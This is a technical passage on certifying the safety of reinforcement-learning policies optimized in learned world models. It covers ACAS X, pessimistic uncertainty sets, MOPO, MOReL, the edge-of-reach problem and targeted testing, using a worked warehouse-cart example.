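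A second model is most informative when it is based on a different kind of evidence from the first. One example is a physical simulator that uses braking data from a test stand. Disagreement between the two models is enough reason to withhold the certificate until engineers have explained it, even though it does not show which model is wrong.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The developers of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, optimized its policy in one model and tested it in others. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses hand-written rules and assumes that pilots respond in a fixed way. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this contributed to a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed an air traffic controller's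 instructions instead of TCAS, and the system did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft.

For ACAS X, engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned large penalties to near collisions and small ones to alerts. They divided the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, and an algorithm worked backward from the moment of potential collision to find the best advice for each. The advice is stored in a table that the aircraft's computer reads once per second.

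The tests used other sources. Kochenderfer and colleagues report simulations with recorded radar data. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes sets of simulated encounters that engineers have used to evaluate several versions of ACAS X. One set comes from a statistical model of nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model reproduces how air traffic control makes two aircraft's paths depend on each other. Engineers designed another set around hovering aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares ACAS X with TCAS on several such datasets. It also reports that RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

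Mid-air collisions are too rare for direct measurement to have replaced these simulations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet transports now have about one per 650 million flight hours.

The tests were not fully independent of the design. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on both the optimization and the US encounter model, so the two may share assumptions. Radar data recorded before ACAS X was in service can show how aircraft approach each other, but not how pilots respond to its advice. The program did have advantages that many AI developers lack, because aircraft obey well-understood physics and the radar data did not depend on the policy under test.

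### Following the gap as optimization increases

A single comparison may miss a problem that a series would show. Engineers can save the policy at several stages of optimization and plot each version's score in the model against an independent estimate of its performance. Both rise if the policy is really improving, but once it begins to exploit the model's errors, its score in the model keeps rising while the independent estimate levels off or falls.

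Such a turning point can appear in planning too. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses learned models to choose actions in simulated control tasks. In some tasks, planning further ahead or spending more optimization steps on each plan made performance worse. Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason, especially when a plan extends further than the runs the model was trained on.

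Suppose the optimizer gradually raises the cart's share of fast steps. The last column repeats the log's effective sample size, in runs, when engineers use whole-run weights to estimate each policy's safety.

| Share of fast steps | Runs with a collision, in the model | Runs with a collision, in reality | Equivalent number of logged runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 500 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 409 |
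| 5% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 25 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 4.1% | less than 1 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 30% | practically 0 |

The gap grows with each row, but the evidence for it runs out. At 5% fast steps, the real collision rate is about twice the limit, yet 25 runs would probably contain no collisions. Weighting single steps keeps more of the log usable, but doesn't help if the log contains no fast collisions. A second model can provide a full curve, but if it shares the first model's data or architecture, the two curves can rise together.

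Engineers who pick the version with the highest independent estimate need fresh data to evaluate it, as the drop from 45% to 34% in Kieto's games shows.

### Where the predicted advantage comes from

A policy's predicted improvement over the old one breaks down into contributions from single steps:

Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) = Σ_t E[ Â_t(s_t, a_t) ].

Here Â_t(s, a) is the model's predicted gain from taking action a in state s at step t and then following the old policy, instead of following the old policy from that step on. The expectation is over simulated runs of the new policy. Engineers can add up these contributions for each kind of situation and compare the totals with how well the log covers each one.

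In the model, with the points used above, the cart's new policy earns about 8.9 points more per run than the old controller. This advantage comes entirely from fast steps, which make up 1% of the log. A fast step loses its advantage if its collision risk exceeds about 0.5%. Even if all 100 logged fast steps ended safely, the data would be consistent with a risk of up to 3%, so the log cannot show that the advantage is real. An advantage from steps that the log covers well would be much less suspicious.

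For a more detailed check, Kieto started the model and the real game from the same state, gave both the same actions and compared the results. Even after retraining on the policy's own games, the model predicted only 42% of the real number of hero deaths and 17% of the real number of stuns, which briefly disable an opponent. It predicted close to the right number of destroyed towers. The policy was good at destroying towers, rarely used stuns to set up kills and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that the policy's strengths and weaknesses follow those of the model, but did not test this by changing how the model treats a single mechanic. Ability use does not fit this pattern, because the model predicted twice as many uses as really occurred, yet the policy used abilities at a normal rate.

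This inspection can fail if the categories omit a relevant variable, for example if engineers sort the cart's steps by location but not by speed. Disagreement among several models does not reliably reveal poor coverage either, because models that share data and architecture can all predict the same false advantage.

### Runs that break known rules

Some exploited errors are visible in a single simulated run. A fireball should not vanish because the player steps sideways, and a car should not jump from a hazard to a safe place, as one did in the driving model that Seo and colleagues tested. Engineers can write automatic checks for such errors, for example by flagging any object that passes through a wall, exceeds a maximum speed or disappears.

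A random sample of runs may miss rare violations, so engineers can search for them with an optimizer. They could adapt the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in a failure. The paper applies this method to simulated encounters with ACAS X. For a world model, the search would look for likely runs that break a rule, starting with runs of the policy under test.

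Finding no rule violations can be weak evidence that the model is accurate. If engineers built a rule into the model's architecture, every run will obey it, including runs with wrong outcomes. If they derived the rules from the same logs used to train the model, the rules may have the same gaps. Many errors also break no rule. A fast step without a collision is possible, so each simulated run of the cart looks realistic, and the model is wrong only about how often collisions happen.

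### Repairing a model with human preferences

People can often recognize an impossible event even when they could not demonstrate the correct behavior. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using this ability to repair a world model without new data from the environment. A person sees two imagined runs and chooses the one that looks more physically realistic. The person has to judge realism because judging success at the task could reinforce the model's errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, a run reaches a maze's exit in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7, and a person judging success might prefer the first.

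Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to run σ. The method treats the probability that a person prefers run σ₀ to run σ₁ as

1 / ( 1 + exp( ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀) ) ),

and adjusts the model to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Realistic runs then become more probable in the model, and unrealistic ones less so.

Each choice carries little information, so with randomly selected comparisons the method needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to ordinary training on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts its comparisons from states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ most. On a sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 labels reduced the prediction error from 1.32 to 0.21 with RENEW and to 0.42 with random selection. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the original model, while random selection made it worse.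 In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88% to 94–97%.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the labels instead of people, and each comparison covered a single step in a small environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not test whether policies optimized in the repaired models performed better in reality. The method also produces few questions about errors that all members of the ensemble share.

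RENEW could remove a passage through a wall, but it would help little with the cart. A person shown one fast step with a collision and one without could not tell whether collisions should occur in 2% or 0.01% of fast steps. Once engineers have trained a model on people's judgments of realism, they also can no longer use the same judgments as an independent test of it.

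## Verifying against pessimistic models

A policy can exploit the errors of a single world model, so engineers can guard against this by checking the policy against many models. They put every model consistent with the data into an uncertainty set and judge the policy by how it performs in the model where it does worst. Researchers call this pessimism.

Most research on pessimism concerns training, where an optimizer looks for a policy that does well even if the model is somewhat wrong. Certification instead takes a finished policy and computes an upper bound on its probability of a violation. Pessimistic training does not guarantee that a policy will stay within a safety limit, because training weighs reward against risk. It is also not required for a policy to pass a pessimistic check.

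### A bound that holds for every policy

Let V(π, M) be the probability that policy π violates the specification in model M, and let U be the uncertainty set. The certificate reports the worst case,

V_max(π) = max over M in U of V(π, M).

If U contains the real dynamics P, then V(π, P) is one of the values included in the maximum, so V(π, P) ≤ V_max(π). The proof does not depend on any property of π, so the bound holds however engineers chose the policy.

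A set built from random data may not contain the real dynamics. Suppose it contains them with probability at least 1−δ. Whenever it does, the inequality holds for all policies at once, so an optimizer can search a million policies using the same data, and the bound for the policy it picks still holds with probability at least 1−δ. A confidence interval for one policy chosen in advance doesn't give this protection from the optimizer's curse.

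The set must be wider to cover all maneuvers at once. The earlier log has 50 attempts at each of 20 maneuvers, each with a true collision risk of 2%. For one maneuver chosen in advance, 50 attempts without a collision give a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on its collision risk. For all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, engineers can set each one at 99.75% confidence, which raises the limit for a maneuver with no collisions to 11.3%. That limit remains valid even if the optimizer picks the maneuver because it has no recorded collisions.

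### Building the set from counts

A world model with states, actions and transition probabilities is a Markov decision process. In a robust Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a set of possible transition probabilities. An interval Markov decision process defines that set by a lower and an upper limit on each probability.

To build a pessimistic model from a log, engineers count how often each action in each state led to each next state. If k of the n recorded steps for a state-action pair led to s′, the estimated probability is k/n, and a confidence interval around it gives lower and upper limits on the true probability. Engineers can also include every distribution within some total variation distance of the observed frequencies. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard bound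 in which this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If a state-action pair never occurs in the log, every distribution over next states remains possible.

The verifier then works backward from the end of the run:

u_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · max over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′) · u_{t+1}(s′).

Here u_t(s) is the worst-case probability of a violation from state s at step t. It equals 1 after a violation and 0 at the end of a run without one. With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. The verifier gives each next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

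Suppose a step can lead to a collision (probability 0 to 0.03), a narrow aisle (0.2 to 0.4) or an open aisle (0.6 to 0.8). The lower limits add up to 0.8. In the worst case, 0.03 of the remaining 0.2 goes to the collision and 0.17 to the narrow aisle, so the probabilities are 0.03, 0.37 and 0.60.

The choice of confidence interval matters when accidents are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives a one-sided 95% margin of √(ln 20 / 2n). For the cart's 9,900 slow steps, the margin is about 0.012, so even a cart that always drove slowly might collide in about 22% of runs. If one of those steps ended in a collision, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 0.00048, about 25 times lower.

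### The cart in the worst case

Suppose the cart's log contains one slow collision and no fast one. The upper limit on the fast risk is then about 3%, or 2.95% before rounding. For collisions to occur in at most 1% of 20-step runs, the average risk per step must not exceed 0.000502. If engineers take the slow risk of 0.0001 as known, the share f of fast steps must satisfy

0.0295 · f + 0.0001 · (1−f) ≤ 0.000502,

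so f can be at most about 1.4%. The old controller's share was 1%, and the new policy's is 90%. At 1.4%, the cart would really collide in about 0.7% of runs, so the certificate would be correct, but it permits little beyond past behavior. If the log contained one fast collision, the upper limit would be 4.7% and the permitted share 0.9%, less than the old controller's own.

The slow risk is uncertain too. If it is at its upper limit of 0.00048, a cart that never goes fast would collide in 0.95% of runs, so a controller could pass this test only if fewer than one in 1,000 of its steps were fast. The old controller would fail, because the two upper limits together allow collisions in 1.5% of its runs. But counting collisions directly over its whole log, which contains one in 10,000 steps, gives an upper limit of only 0.94%.

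The worst case is higher because it combines the largest plausible slow risk with the largest plausible fast risk, although both are unlikely to be that high. The backward calculation relies on choosing the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. Engineers can reduce this excess by using direct evidence about a policy, but they have none for the new policy.

### When the set misses the real dynamics

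Suppose the engineers assume a single collision risk for both speeds and put a 95% confidence interval around it. One collision in 10,000 steps gives an upper limit of 0.00047 per step. The worst-case collision risk is then 0.94% per run for every policy, so the new policy passes, although it collides in about 30% of runs. The interval allows for error in the estimated risk, but every model in the set still assigns the same risk to both speeds.

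An ensemble has the same weakness if engineers treat its members as the uncertainty set, because all the members can share an error. Hidden confounding and people's reactions to the new policy can also put the real dynamics outside an uncertainty set built from counts.

Some methods instead include every model whose average error over the data is within a chosen limit, which Ni and colleagues describe as one of the main forms of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. The resulting set automatically allows larger errors where data are scarce. With a limit of 0.001 on the average total variation distance, for example, it would include a cart model that is exact on slow steps but has an error of 0.1 on fast ones, which make up only 1% of the data. But someone has to justify the limit, and the log alone is not enough to establish an average error that small when fast steps are this rare.

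### MOPO's penalty

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, were the earliest to train policies pessimistically in learned world models from a fixed log. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's one-step error, and λ converts that error into lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds the total variation distance, λ is γ/(1−γ), because one wrong step can lose at most all the later reward. The simulation lemma then implies that, for any policy, the penalized return in the model is no higher than the real return.

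The inequality can also be used for a certificate. If the only reward is −1 for a violation and there is no discounting, then λ = 1, and the real violation probability is at most the model's probability plus the expected sum of u over a run. With a fast risk of up to 3%, this limits the violation probability of the cart's new policy to about 54%. The interval calculation gives a smaller limit of 42% because it does not count a second collision in the same run.

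With a correct u, MOPO would train a safe cart. In the earlier example, a fast step scores 0.5 points more than a slow one in the model, and a collision subtracts 100 points. An unmodeled collision risk of 3% could therefore subtract 3 points, enough to make slow driving the better choice.

Yu and colleagues have no such u for a neural network, so they use the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee and let the user set λ. The cart's model predicts the same small risk, and therefore the same standard deviation, at both speeds. Both speeds would receive the same penalty, and the optimizer would still select the higher speed.

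A penalty based on variance can also understate rare accidents when it does approximate a worst case. Ni and colleagues derive such a penalty by letting an adversary change the model at a cost of α per unit of relative entropy, a measure of how far two distributions differ. If V is the value of the next state, the adversary's best result is

−α · ln E[exp(−V/α)] ≈ E[V] − Var(V) / (2α).

The approximation works when V/α varies little. Suppose a collision has value −1 and any other outcome has value 0, the model's collision risk is 0.0001, and α is 0.1. The exact formula gives −0.116, while the variance formula gives −0.0006, which underestimates the worst case by a factor of almost 200.

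MOPO did work well on some tasks that require behavior outside the data. In one test, the data came from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the data and 2,971 for a similar method without a penalty. The data covered the robot's whole training history, so they were more varied than a log from one cautious controller.

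Other results were much worse. On data for a one-legged robot that included an expert's runs, MOPO scored 23.7 and simple imitation scored 111.9, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In theory, MOPO should do at least about as well as the policy that produced the data, so either the uncertainty estimate or the optimization must have fallen short. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include it. The method is still used, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's penalty for training real robots.

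### MOReL's absorbing state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if its one-step model error is guaranteed to be at most α. An unknown pair always leads to an extra state called HALT, which a run never leaves and where every step gives a reward of −κ.

If κ equals R, the largest size a reward can have, and the starting states are correct, then every policy satisfies

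pessimistic value ≤ real value + 2γRα / (1−γ)².

To obtain a certificate, engineers can count HALT as a violation. The real probability of a violation in an n-step run is then at most the probability of reaching a violation or HALT in the model, plus nα.

This bound is stricter than the interval set because it treats every unknown step as a certain collision. Suppose the cart's slow steps are known exactly and its fast steps are unknown. At the old controller's 1% share of fast steps, 18% of runs would reach HALT. To stay within the 1% limit, only 0.04% of steps could be fast, compared with 1.4% when the verifier allows for a 3% risk on each fast step. MOPO's penalty is also less strict, since it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two methods as variants of the same idea, one ending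 runs early and the other subtracting from the reward.

Ending a simulated run early is pessimistic only if it lowers the policy's return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends runs in uncertain regions and gives them zero reward from then on. When rewards are positive, this penalizes the policy for entering such a region. But if the only reward is a negative one for collisions, zero is the highest possible reward, and an optimizer would favor policies that leave the data distribution early.

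In practice, Kidambi and colleagues label a pair unknown when the predictions of four models differ by more than a tuned threshold. This label guarantees nothing about α. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the released code had no HALT state and used a different penalty from the published one. The experiments therefore test a variant of the method in the theorem.

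MOReL still had the best average score on 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. In Kidambi and colleagues' learning curves, the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real value. Without pessimism, real performance often improved at first and then fell after a few hundred updates. MOReL's scores depended heavily on the data. For a four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one.

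### Coverage of the comparison policy

The theory of pessimistic training requires good data only for the policy that serves as the comparison. MOPO's guarantee shows why. Let J(π) be the real return of a policy, J̃(π) its penalized return in the model, π̂ the policy that maximizes J̃, and π any other policy. Then

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π),

where ε_u(π) is the total uncertainty that π meets in the model, with later steps discounted. The first inequality holds because the penalized return never exceeds the real one, and the second because π̂ is the best policy by that measure. In the third, one λ · ε_u(π) is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model underestimating π.

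The uncertainty along the path of π̂ does not appear in the result. If π̂ visits unfamiliar states, J̃(π̂) already includes the full penalty, so the method chooses π̂ only if its predicted reward outweighs that penalty. The data therefore need to cover just one good policy for the method to find one almost as good. If π is the old policy, ε_u(π) should be small, because the model was trained on that policy's data.

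Certification instead requires the models in the set to make similar predictions where the certified policy goes. The worst-case bound is valid with any amount of coverage, but without that agreement it is too high to be useful. The guarantee above also covers only total reward, so π̂ could match the old policy's return while colliding more often if it worked fast enough to offset the collisions.

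Better algorithms cannot remove the need for coverage. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the best policy spends a small fraction ε of its discounted visits on pairs that are absent from the data. For γ of at least 0.95, any method that uses only those data can lose at least

R · ε / [ 4 · (1−γ)² · ln(1/(1−γ)) ]

compared with the best policy. Apart from the logarithm and constant factors, MOReL's own guarantee matches this limit.

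### Staying close to the old policy

Engineers can also keep the new policy in familiar territory by limiting how much it differs from the old one. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, require

2 − C ≤ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ≤ C

for every state and every action that the old policy might take, with C between 1 and 2. The new policy may not take any other action. Methods that guarantee a new policy will be about as good as its predecessor go by the name of safe policy improvement. Earlier versions often used robust Markov decision processes and needed error limits for every state-action pair, which confined them to small problems.

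The new limits allow engineers to use errors measured under the old policy. In slides on *Deep SPI* (2026), the main theorem says that for C = 1/γ,

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ,

where ζ depends on the model's errors in predicting rewards and next states, averaged over the old policy's own steps. The visits to a state after t steps can grow by a factor of at most C^t, and discounting by γ^t offsets this growth when C is 1/γ.

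The permitted changes are small. With γ = 0.99, C is about 1.01, so one update can raise the cart's share of fast steps from 1% to 1.01%. Reaching 90% would take about 550 updates, each with new data from the latest policy. The real collision rate would reach the 1% limit after about 70 updates, when 2% of steps are fast. The theorem does not prevent the rate from reaching that limit, because it compares returns and sets no limit on collisions.

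Even a policy that stays in familiar states can fail if the model has merged states that the policy now needs to distinguish. Delgrange and colleagues describe two states that look equivalent under the old policy because it almost never takes a certain action there. Suppose the action earns 2 points in the first state, which occurs in 90% of runs, and loses 20 in the second, which occurs in the other 10%. A policy that always takes the action loses 0.2 points per run on average, even though the action is best in the more common state. Limiting each update gives the learning process time to separate such states before the policy depends on the difference.

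### The edge-of-reach problem

If penalties work because they counter model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's exact dynamics, which makes the uncertainty penalty zero, and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The test used MOBILE, a leading penalty method, but it also applies to methods that differ from MOBILE only in their penalties, because they become identical when the penalty is zero.

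The table shows some of the results on the same scale, where 100 is expert performance. RAVL is the alternative Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
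| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The penalty method's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets and hardly changed on two. The model had no error, so model error cannot explain these results.

The cause lies in the short simulated runs, often of only one to five steps, that these methods use to keep model errors from accumulating. Each run starts from a state in the data. After each step from s to s′, training updates the estimated value of s using the reward and the current estimate for s′:

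Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach states" for states that no policy can reach before the last step of a run. These states appear as the next state s′ but never as the current state s, so training uses their values without correcting them. If one of these values is too high by chance, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads backward to the states before it.

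Without a penalty, estimated values exceeded 10^10 during training. Values that large would require rewards of about 10^8 per step, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem, although this affected just 0.4% of the states encountered in training. RAVL trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, which keeps untrained values from becoming too high.

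The study explains the earlier successes differently. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty penalties are also large, so a penalty can discourage the policy from visiting them even if the model is accurate. MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value estimates, with coefficients of 0.27 to 0.49. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a penalty measures model error well enough for a certificate.

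Sims and colleagues point out that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. Their conclusion may also apply less to the original MOReL, which they list among the affected methods, because Ni and colleagues report that it plans up to 500 steps ahead. A verifier avoids the problem if it starts from the known final values of a run and works backward to compute every earlier one.

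### The case for averaging over models

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism is often the wrong principle for training. Their method, NEUBAY, treats the models in an ensemble as equally likely and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy bases its actions on the run so far, so it can infer which model fits and adapt.

The paper illustrates the idea with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the data come from it, so nothing is known about the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy plays the first machine in all 100 rounds. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but earns much more if it is better.

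Longer runs help NEUBAY avoid the edge-of-reach problem without a penalty. An error in the value at the end of a simulated run is multiplied by γ^k in the estimate at its start, where k is the run's length. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.007 for 500. NEUBAY often simulates 64 to 512 steps. It still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust the model, since it stops a run only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data.

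The tests covered 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It averaged 80.1 on the main set of 12 movement tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On maze tasks it was far behind, at 28.8 to 64.9. It did relatively well where the recorded behavior was poor and a better policy had to depart from it. It did worst where the data had narrow coverage, as the cart's data does. On one such dataset, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8, although large penalties usually made it worse. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment.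 This is common in this research, but engineers who cannot yet risk a trial cannot do it.

A higher average return does not settle whether a policy is safe, because the average includes models that cannot all be true. Suppose engineers believe there is a 98% chance that the cart's fast risk is 0.0001 and a 2% chance that it is 0.02. The new policy's average collision rate is then

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 0.8%,

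which meets the 1% limit. But the real rate is either 0.2% or 30%. If it is 30%, it is 30% for every cart in the fleet, and running more carts will not average it away. A worst-case check over the two models reports 30%.

The average also depends on what the engineers believed before they saw the data. If they had considered the two risks equally likely, 100 fast steps without a collision would leave a 12% chance of the higher one, and the average collision rate would be 3.7%. To arrive at 2%, they must have given the higher risk an initial probability of only about 13%. Engineers with different initial beliefs could therefore use the same log to justify approval or rejection. An uncertainty set built from counts does not require these initial probabilities, but it does require a confidence level and a correct model structure.

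Exploration also does more harm when a mistake cannot be undone. A bad round on the second slot machine loses one payout, but a cart learns that driving fast is dangerous by colliding with something. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. Engineers could also train with the Bayesian method and use an uncertainty set for the certificate, as long as the verifier includes the policy's memory in the state.

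## Collecting targeted data before deployment

If a policy fails a pessimistic check, the calculation shows which missing data matter most. The cart's worst-case collision rate of 42% comes almost entirely from the risk of driving fast, which could be as high as 3% per step because the data include only 100 fast steps, all without a collision. Another 10,000 steps under the old controller would add only about 100 fast ones, so engineers would learn more from deliberately driving the cart fast for a short period.

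### Ranking the candidate tests

A test of some kind of step is worth more if the target policy takes that step often, if the data leave much room for error there, and if an error would affect the certificate. Multiplying the three gives a simple score for each kind of step x:

score(x) = N(x) · U(x) · S(x).

N is the expected number of such steps per run in the model. U is the largest error that the data still allow in the probability of some event. S is how much that event would raise the probability of a violation. The score is the part of the simulation lemma's error budget that this kind of step could use up, so engineers can compare it with the cart's allowance of 0.008.

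Suppose the warehouse also has a ramp and a charging dock. The old controller never took the ramp, but the new policy takes it once in 1,000 runs. At the dock, the cart may stop a few centimeters short.

| Candidate test | N | U | S | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast driving | 18 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.54 |
| The ramp | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Stopping at the dock | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

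Fast driving could use almost 70 times the allowance. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put it last, behind a ramp that the cart rarely uses. U should come from counts of relevant steps, because an ensemble whose members all predict that fast driving is harmless would give it a score near zero. Engineers need to recompute the scores after each batch of tests. After 1,000 fast steps without a collision, the score for fast driving would be about 0.054, still the highest.

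A statistical model can do this updating automatically. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui et al., 2026) uses one to choose tests of robot policies on real hardware, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. After each trial, the model predicts the policy's score in every untested configuration and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. One of the paper's selection rules picks the trial expected to most reduce the total uncertainty over all configurations. In experiments based on 2,331 real trials, active selection typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with random testing. The method works because similar configurations tend to give similar scores, but this pattern is less certain to hold for rare accidents.

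### How many steps a rare failure requires

If the collision risk per slow step is 0.0001, the new policy can stay within the cart's 1% limit only if its risk per fast step, p, is at most about 0.000547. Observing n fast steps without a collision rules out a higher risk at 95% confidence if (1−p)^n ≤ 0.05. This requires about 5,470 fast steps, or 300 runs of the new policy. The old controller would need about 547,000 steps to produce that many fast ones, 55 times the existing log. If engineers left the ramp and the dock untested, collisions there could account for 0.15 percentage points of the 1% limit, and the required number of fast steps would rise to about 6,500.

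Exposing the fault takes far fewer steps. If the true risk is 2%, 300 fast steps have a 99.8% chance of including at least one collision, compared with 3% if the model's risk of 0.0001 were right. At the 2% risk, the first collision would take 50 fast steps on average, so it makes sense to begin with a small batch. A single collision in 300 steps is strong evidence against the model but weaker evidence that the policy exceeds the limit, since a policy exactly at the limit would have at least one collision 15% of the time, but two or more only about 1% of the time.

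A test that permits no collisions can also reject a good policy. Even if the true collision risk per fast step were 0.0001, the policy would complete 5,470 fast steps without a collision only 58% of the time. Allowing a few collisions reduces this problem but requires more steps.

| Collisions allowed | Fast steps needed | Chance of passing if the fast risk is 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,470 | 58% |
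| 1 | 8,670 | 78% |
| 2 | 11,500 | 89% |

Engineers have to choose a row of the table before the test starts. If they begin with the first row and move to the second after a collision, the chance of approving an unsafe policy exceeds 5%. The figures also hold only if steps are independent and represent the conditions of use, so thousands of steps in one dry aisle provide little evidence about a wet one.

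Changing the policy may be easier than testing it as it is. If the cart went fast on only 10% of its steps, the risk on fast steps could be as high as 0.0041 and still be acceptable, so about 725 collision-free fast steps would be enough.

### Dividing the trials between actions

If engineers want to estimate a policy's average result, running that policy is often not the best way to collect data. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2022), in *ReVar*, start from a known result for a single decision. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), and the outcome of that action has standard deviation σ(a), then n(a) trials of each action give an estimate with variance

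Σ_a π(a)² · σ(a)² / n(a).

For a fixed total number of trials, this is smallest when n(a) is proportional to π(a) · σ(a). The standard deviation of a collision with probability p is √(p(1−p)), which is about 0.14 for the cart's fast steps and 0.01 for its slow ones. About 99% of the trials should therefore be fast, even though only 90% of the policy's steps are fast.

The standard deviations are unknown before the test. If engineers estimated them from a log without fast collisions, they would get zero for fast steps and assign no trials to those steps. ReVar avoids this by using an upper confidence limit on each standard deviation.

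When a trial has several steps, each action also determines which states the trial reaches later. In one of the paper's examples, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The variances of their immediate rewards are 400 and 600, which alone would give the first action 45% of the trials. But the first action leads to a state where the reward variance is 400, compared with 4 after the second action. Counting both steps raises the first action's share to about 54%. The exact formula applies only if each state can be reached by a single path. It also minimizes the average squared error, while a certificate requires an upper limit on the probability of a rare event, so engineers should treat the shares as a guide.

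### Collecting data under the new policy

Ross and Bagnell propose collecting data in rounds. In each round, half of the new steps come from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as the behavior of an expert or the old controller. Engineers then refit the model to all the data collected so far and optimize a new policy in it for the next round.

The benefit appears in the bounds. With one batch of data, the new policy's shortfall relative to a comparison policy can grow with

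½ · (c_new + c_comp) · (model error),

where each c is the largest coverage ratio for that policy. Nobody knows c_new before optimization. With repeated collection, only c_comp remains, because the model now trains on the steps that each new policy takes.

Training mixes in exploration data because a limited model may be unable to fit everything. If data from the learned policies dominate, the fit can sacrifice accuracy elsewhere, and the optimizer may never find a better behavior. Take a cart model with a single risk for both speeds. Trained only on the new policy's steps, it would predict a collision risk of 1.8% at either speed, so slowing down would appear to have no benefit. With an even mixture, it would predict about 0.9%, which is badly wrong for both speeds. That large error shows that the model needs a separate risk for each speed. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is similarly that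 either the method finds a good policy or no model in the chosen class fits the combined data well.

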